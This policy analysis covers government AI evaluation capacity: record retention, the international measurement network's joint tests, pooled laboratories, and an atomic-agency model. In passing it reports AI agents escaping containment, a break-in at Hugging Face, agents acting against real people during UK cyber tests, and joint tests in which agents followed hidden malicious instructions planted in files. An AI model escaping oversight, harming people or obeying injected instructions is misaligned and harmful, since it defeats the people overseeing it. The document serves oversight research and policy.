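Supporters of reporting rules can reply that experts will need the records later. The drafters of the EU Code noted that information about an incident is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it before they learn that something went wrong. In the Hugging Face case, METR's team could study what the agents had done weeks earlier because OpenAI still had the transcripts. Records can't undo a catastrophe, but developers have a reason to behave better if they know an expert may later read their logs.

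This reply depends on developers keeping the right records. The earlier New York bill would have made them record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep those records until five years after the model was withdrawn. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill would also have let the attorney general see the full safety plan on request. The final law includes neither requirement. It makes developers keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but the invented developer could delete the logs of its 55% runs without breaking that rule.

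The EU Code is better on this point. A developer must report all evaluation results relevant to a model's systemic risks, explain how it drew out the model's abilities, and supply at least five random samples from each relevant test. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. An AI Office that hires better engineers in 2028 could therefore still challenge a report from 2026 within the legal time limit. The Code doesn't clearly require developers to keep every raw log, and adding that requirement would be useful. Storing logs costs very little compared with training a model, and a clerk can check that they exist by asking for a few at random.

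## Can countries pool their capacity to evaluate AI models?

Well-kept logs are useful only to a country with people who can interpret them, and most countries have few such people. Not every country needs a full team, because a frontier model is much the same product in every country. In pooled evaluation, several countries share staff, tests, computing power or results. Arrangements can range from a common handbook to an international agency with inspectors.

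| Form | What countries share | Who gets access to the model | Who pays | What stays national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Guidance, software and tests that needn't stay secret | Nobody new | Each country, for its own staff | All testing and enforcement |
| Joint tests | Tasks, translations and analysis | The institutes that run the model | Each country, for its own part | Conclusions and enforcement |
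| Mutual recognition | Results | The country that runs the test | The country that runs the test | The choice to accept a result or retest |
| Lent staff and computers | People and chips | The host's team, including visitors | Home countries pay salaries, hosts pay for computing | Enforcement |
| Common laboratory | Permanent staff, secure computers and private tests | The laboratory | All members, by an agreed formula | Laws, formal demands to developers, penalties |
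| Inspection agency | All of these, plus a legal right to enter and check | The agency's inspectors | All members, under a treaty | Courts and most penalties |

Only an inspection agency would add legal powers. Japan could join a shared laboratory, however good, and still be unable to fine the hypothetical developer for hiding its 55% figure.

### A network without powers

Governments already share methods and run some joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India aren't members. The network can't compel a developer to hand over a model, order a member to run a test or penalise anyone.

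The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members changed the name about a year later and refocused their work on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Britain then became the coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported. The American centre, CAISI, also takes part. In February, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate American interests and "gold-standard measurement science". That is compatible with agreeing on common evaluation methods, but it doesn't suggest much interest in sharing testing facilities.

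The members finished their first guidance on best practice in July 2026, 20 months after they founded the network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how evaluators can make their results comparable, for example by paying attention to the settings a model runs with and the criteria for scoring it. In separate advice, France's institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time, compute or staff first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. A small regulator can follow this advice at almost no cost.

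### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean testers led a pilot in November 2024. The second test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

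The third and largest test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States did not take part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the main results, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods in full. In the part that Singapore led, the members gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the agents couldn't hurt anyone. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. A third group consisted of innocent but risky requests, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

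As agents, the larger model behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the smaller one in at most 35%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%, though the models and subjects were different. The members also used two other models as automatic graders, which disagreed with human graders in 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the automatic graders were too lenient.

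Britain led the part on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, then changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. Repeating a task up to five times made the results noticeably more certain, but going from five to ten added little. The models ran into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so officials can't assume that every failure shows a lack of ability.

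Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for better models, and its later cyber tests showed that it didn't. If the network had made 2.5 million tokens its permanent standard in 2025, every member that followed it would now be underestimating frontier models. Shared methods need frequent revision, and ten governments must agree on each change.

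The members designed these tests to improve their methods rather than to judge particular products. They didn't name the models in the third test, so no regulator could have used its results against a developer.

### Who ran the models

A country can take part in a joint test without learning how to run one. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each of the ten members did in the three tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran models in both later tests, and France, South Korea and the AI Office did so in the third.

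Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three tests. In the third test, Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored the results with its own tools. Canadian researchers translated tasks and analysed results. Canada is rich, so poverty can't fully explain the lack of runs, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

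Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", which more resources on the same terms wouldn't close. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test and have the right to publish. Their evidence on grading supports this recommendation. The automatic graders in the third test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's staff, who could probably spot mistakes in Kiswahili better than anyone else in the network, didn't control the grading tools.

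The AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as a contribution of deep technical expertise. It was useful practice, but in an enforcement case the office would have to choose the tasks itself and defend that choice against a developer's experts.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint test by the whole network, but smaller groups have continued testing together. Singapore and South Korea's institutes tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and published the results in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Two institutes that have worked together before can move much faster than ten, as the quick British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed.

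### Accepting results and lending people

Under mutual recognition, one country tests a model and others rely on the result. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this with chemicals since 1981, accepting one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and good laboratory practice. The arrangement works because the methods are fairly settled and inspectors visit the laboratories. AI evaluators have a first handbook but no such inspections. They also lack agreed rules for some basic problems, such as how to score a model that cheats, so a country that accepted another's score would need to know which rule produced it.

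When countries recognise each other's safety approvals, one regulator's mistake can spread to the others, as happened in aviation. Other countries had long relied heavily on American approval of American aircraft, so when the FAA failed to understand the software on the 737 MAX, many of them missed the problem too. After the crashes, Europe's aviation regulator did its own review and test flights before it let the aircraft return to service, which it could do because it had kept its own engineers. A country that recognises foreign AI tests likewise needs the right to retest and at least a few people who can tell when a retest is worthwhile.

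Countries can train evaluators cheaply by lending them to another country's institute. A Norwegian or Kenyan evaluator could spend a year at the UK's institute. The home government would pay the salary, and the host would provide computers and access to models. Police officers from many countries already work together in Europol's cybercrime taskforce. However, developers would have to agree to let foreign officials see their unreleased models, and the host might offer the best visitors permanent jobs.

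Countries can also share computers. The EU and its members jointly buy supercomputers and divide the computing time roughly according to how much each paid. But ordinary tests cost so little to run that sharing computers wouldn't help much, unless they are in a facility secure enough to hold a developer's model weights.

### What leaders signed in autumn 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents led heads of government to take up pooling. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to "trusted evaluation"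 for countries in every region. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds.

By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The American government was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

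Nine governments signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November: Britain, France, Japan, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list does not include the United States, China, India or Germany, nor Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The European Commission, which has stronger powers over frontier developers than any of the nine governments, is also not on the list.

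Some of the declaration's commitments are fairly firm. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and results. Developers committed to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

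The parts that matter most for enforcement are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company can comply without changing what it does. The signatories recognised the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. They set no deadline or budget and named nobody to run the repository.

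| Initiative | What participants committed to | What is still an aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | Nothing specific | Mandatory tests, shared incident reports, an international institution |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Standard-format findings, a public repository, disclosure by developers, channels for whistleblowers | A common evaluation framework, a mechanism for sharing incidents |
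| UK-Norway statement, 12 November | To explore cooperation and stay in contact | Shared testing practice, joint work on computing |
| Manchester Compact, for 2027 | Nothing yet, as no text exists to sign | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, beneficial use |

Three days after Paris, British and Norwegian ministers signed a statement of intent. It covers the exchange of good practice in testing between the UK's institute and AI Norway. It also covers cooperation on computing, though this concerns hosting and hardware rather than evaluation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations and depends on available resources. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway also plans to follow up the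 September call when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain's G20 presidency to produce a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check them, and AI does good rather than harm. The most practical part of *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) is Burnham's offer to open the AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. He didn't say how many foreign officials the institute could help or whether they would see unreleased models.

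The G20 includes the United States, China and India, all absent from the earlier texts, but it works by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain intends to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until that law passes, Britain will have no frontier AI regulator of its own to act on the results of the tests it offers to run for other countries.

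### Canada's stability board

Canada has made the most specific proposal by a middle power, a country with some influence but no leading frontier developer. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compares such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

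The Financial Stability Board agrees on standards that its members apply at home. It has no legal power over banks and doesn't inspect them. A board that tested AI models would need evaluators, secure computers and access to the models, so it would be more like a shared laboratory than like the Financial Stability Board. Canada hasn't publicly explained who would pay for these or whether a bad result would stop a model's release.

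Solomon said on 3 December that a board must start work very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The think tanks that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support the board. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels is renewing its push for a global pact because the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress has weakened President Trump.

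### An atomic agency for AI

The institution proposed in the September call, which would enable verification, resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Belfield described in 2024 how an International AI Agency could grow in stages. Governments would run their first frontier evaluations, build up the network of institutes and agree on safeguards at summits. The agency would then monitor whether countries followed the safeguards, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. So far, governments have run their first evaluations and partly built up the network.

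In Belfield's plan, national regulators would still supervise companies, and the agency would check that the national systems worked. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear medicine and power. A second treaty would give countries a reason to join by allowing only those with a certified regulatory system to import the most advanced chips.

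That would put a lot of pressure on a country that buys its chips abroad, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China, which is building its own industry. Belfield expected the scheme to take years or decades. He also assumed that AI progress would continue to depend mainly on ever-larger amounts of computing, and said that his proposals would make much less sense if it didn't.

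Several nuclear methods would transfer well to AI. Chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count and compare with sales records. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each controlled nuclear item. According to Ansari, infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. He also argues that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves a trace, which is the standard nuclear inspectors work to.

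AI institutes could adopt another nuclear practice without a treaty. The IAEA has samples analysed by laboratories in several countries so that nobody has to trust a single laboratory. The institutes could likewise test the same model separately and compare their results before discussing them.

Laboratories that measure the same uranium sample correctly get the same answer, but two careful teams can get results of 12% and 55% from the same AI model. The IAEA also has a rough threshold for danger, as it treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. No amount of computing has such a clear meaning. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector's inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. Power use can indicate that a large computing job is running, but by itself it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate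 of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. He concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed.

The biggest difference is political. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers do so only voluntarily. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there. Exempting the leading powers was acceptable for nuclear material, but for AI it would leave out nearly everything worth inspecting.

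Inspectors also need access to the right places. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not discover its secret weapons programme. The agency later obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. In July 2026, an AI agency that could count OpenAI's chips but not examine its internal tests would have learned nothing about the agents that were about to escape.

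A more modest agency could start sooner, with a small staff and no inspectors. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists proposed an international body that would standardise ways of containing AI models and keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures, and the reports would eventually become public. Such a body might have helped developers and the UK's institute learn from one another's containment failures in 2026, provided they reported them promptly.

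### The sums for 20 countries

Suppose 20 countries each plan to spend €30 million a year on their own institute, or €600 million in all. They could instead share one laboratory that costs €100 million a year, and each spend €2 million on a national team that can understand and use its results. The total would then be €140 million, a saving of 77%.

| Arrangement | Total per year | Per country |
|---|---|---|
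| 20 separate institutes | €600 million | €30 million |
| One shared laboratory and 20 national teams | €140 million | €7 million |
| Two shared laboratories and 20 national teams | €240 million | €12 million |
| One laboratory, after five countries leave | €130 million | €8.7 million |
| One laboratory for only eight countries | €116 million | €14.5 million |

In general, if a laboratory costs F, a national team costs s and a separate institute costs S, pooling is cheaper for *n* countries when

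F/n + s < S, or n > F/(S − s).

With these figures, F/(S − s) is 100/28, or about 3.6, so four countries are enough. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries could halve their costs without waiting for the G20.

Pooling among these 20 countries saves money only for those that would otherwise have spent more than €7 million. Canada's institute gets an average of C$10 million a year, or about €6 million, so Canada would pay slightly more under the shared plan than it does now, though it would get a far better laboratory.

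The effect on staffing matters more. If a fifth of each budget goes to computing and other equipment, and an employee costs about €300,000 a year, each separate institute could employ 80 people. If 45% of them were evaluators, as in the hypothetical unit, the 20 institutes would need 720 evaluators in total. The earlier rough count was only about 190 outside the AI companies. The shared laboratory would need about 120, and each national team of six or seven would need perhaps two, for a total of 160. Recruiting even that many would take years, but governments could not recruit 720 however much they spent.

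Pooling could also make small fines a deterrent when combined. Suppose each of the 20 countries can fine the hypothetical developer only €2 million, and each has a 53% chance of succeeding because it can rely on the laboratory's tests. The expected total is about €21 million, just above the €20 million the developer gains by lying. One such country alone wouldn't deter it. This assumes that all 20 have suitable laws and are willing to use them, which is far from true today.

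### Secrecy and consent

Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share. Evaluators who study whether a model can help build a biological weapon need secret government information, and an intelligence agency won't give it to 20 countries at once. If each of the 20 countries had a 2% chance of leaking a secret test in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 33%.

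Leaks also spoil tests, so the public repository promised in Paris should contain methods and results, but not the private tasks. Canada's institute has likewise recommended that evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold details that could help an attacker. A laboratory could let a small group of cleared staff see the sensitive tasks and give member governments only the findings. Members would then have to trust work they couldn't fully check, though each could nominate one cleared expert to review it.

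Developers' consent may be a bigger obstacle. A company that lets British testers see an unreleased model may not want officials from 20 countries to see it, especially if some of them can fine it. The joint tests provide little evidence about this, because the hacking tests used open models that anyone can download.

EU law offers a partial solution, because the European Commission can demand access and appoint outside experts, who could include the laboratory's staff if they were independent enough. But the Commission couldn't simply pass a developer's secrets to Kenya or Canada. Those countries would need similar laws, or an agreement under which the laboratory told them only whether a model had passed. Twenty countries with a large combined market could also require developers to cooperate with the laboratory before selling there. The signatories of the September call include Germany,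 Spain, Canada and Australia, so ignoring the group would be expensive for developers.

### Free-riding and common errors

Any country can read a public result without paying for it. Britain already accepts this when its institute gives away software and publishes findings. In the illustration, a country that left the shared laboratory would save €5 million in fees, and if five countries left, each remaining member would pay only €1.7 million more. The laboratory could probably survive that, and it could reserve confidential results and early warnings for paying members.

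Members would do more damage by paying the fee and cutting their national teams. A finance ministry might well ask why the country needs evaluators when a laboratory abroad employs 120. Without its own evaluators, the country couldn't decide what to ask the laboratory, notice a doubtful result or defend a good one in court. Kenya's and Canada's roles in the joint tests suggest that these staff should run some models themselves as well as read reports.

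A single laboratory would also spread its mistakes to every member. Suppose it misses one dangerous ability in ten. If a second laboratory had the same miss rate but made its mistakes independently, the chance that both missed a given ability would be 1%. But if half of the first laboratory's misses came from methods that both used, such as a token limit set too low, the chance would be about 5%. A second laboratory is therefore much more useful when it has different tests and software. Countries should be readier to share formats and findings than to standardise every detail of testing.

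Even careful groups make simple errors. The full report on the network's third test found that Model E's accuracy fell at higher randomness settings, while Model F was less affected. UK AISI's published summary swaps the two models, so an official who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both.

### Slow decisions and host governments

Developers may replace a model before 20 governments have agreed on how to test it. Members of a shared laboratory could avoid most of this delay by voting only on the budget, the director and general rules for choosing models, and letting the director decide what to test each week. Governments find it hard to give up this control, particularly when a result might embarrass a company based in their country, but a laboratory that needed unanimous approval for each test would be close to useless.

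The country hosting a shared laboratory could refuse visas, cut off computing or press for a favourable result, and the developer's home government could block access from abroad. The United States has already used export controls against Anthropic's most capable models. A treaty could protect the laboratory's staff and premises from the host, as Austria's agreement with the IAEA does for the agency in Vienna, but it couldn't force a third country to allow a model to be exported.

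Accidents can also close a laboratory. After AI agents acted against real people during its tests, the UK's institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around the end of September 2026, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If 20 countries had depended on that one facility, all of them would have lost those tests. In the illustration, a second laboratory in another country would cost each member €5 million a year, and it could keep testing while the first was shut.
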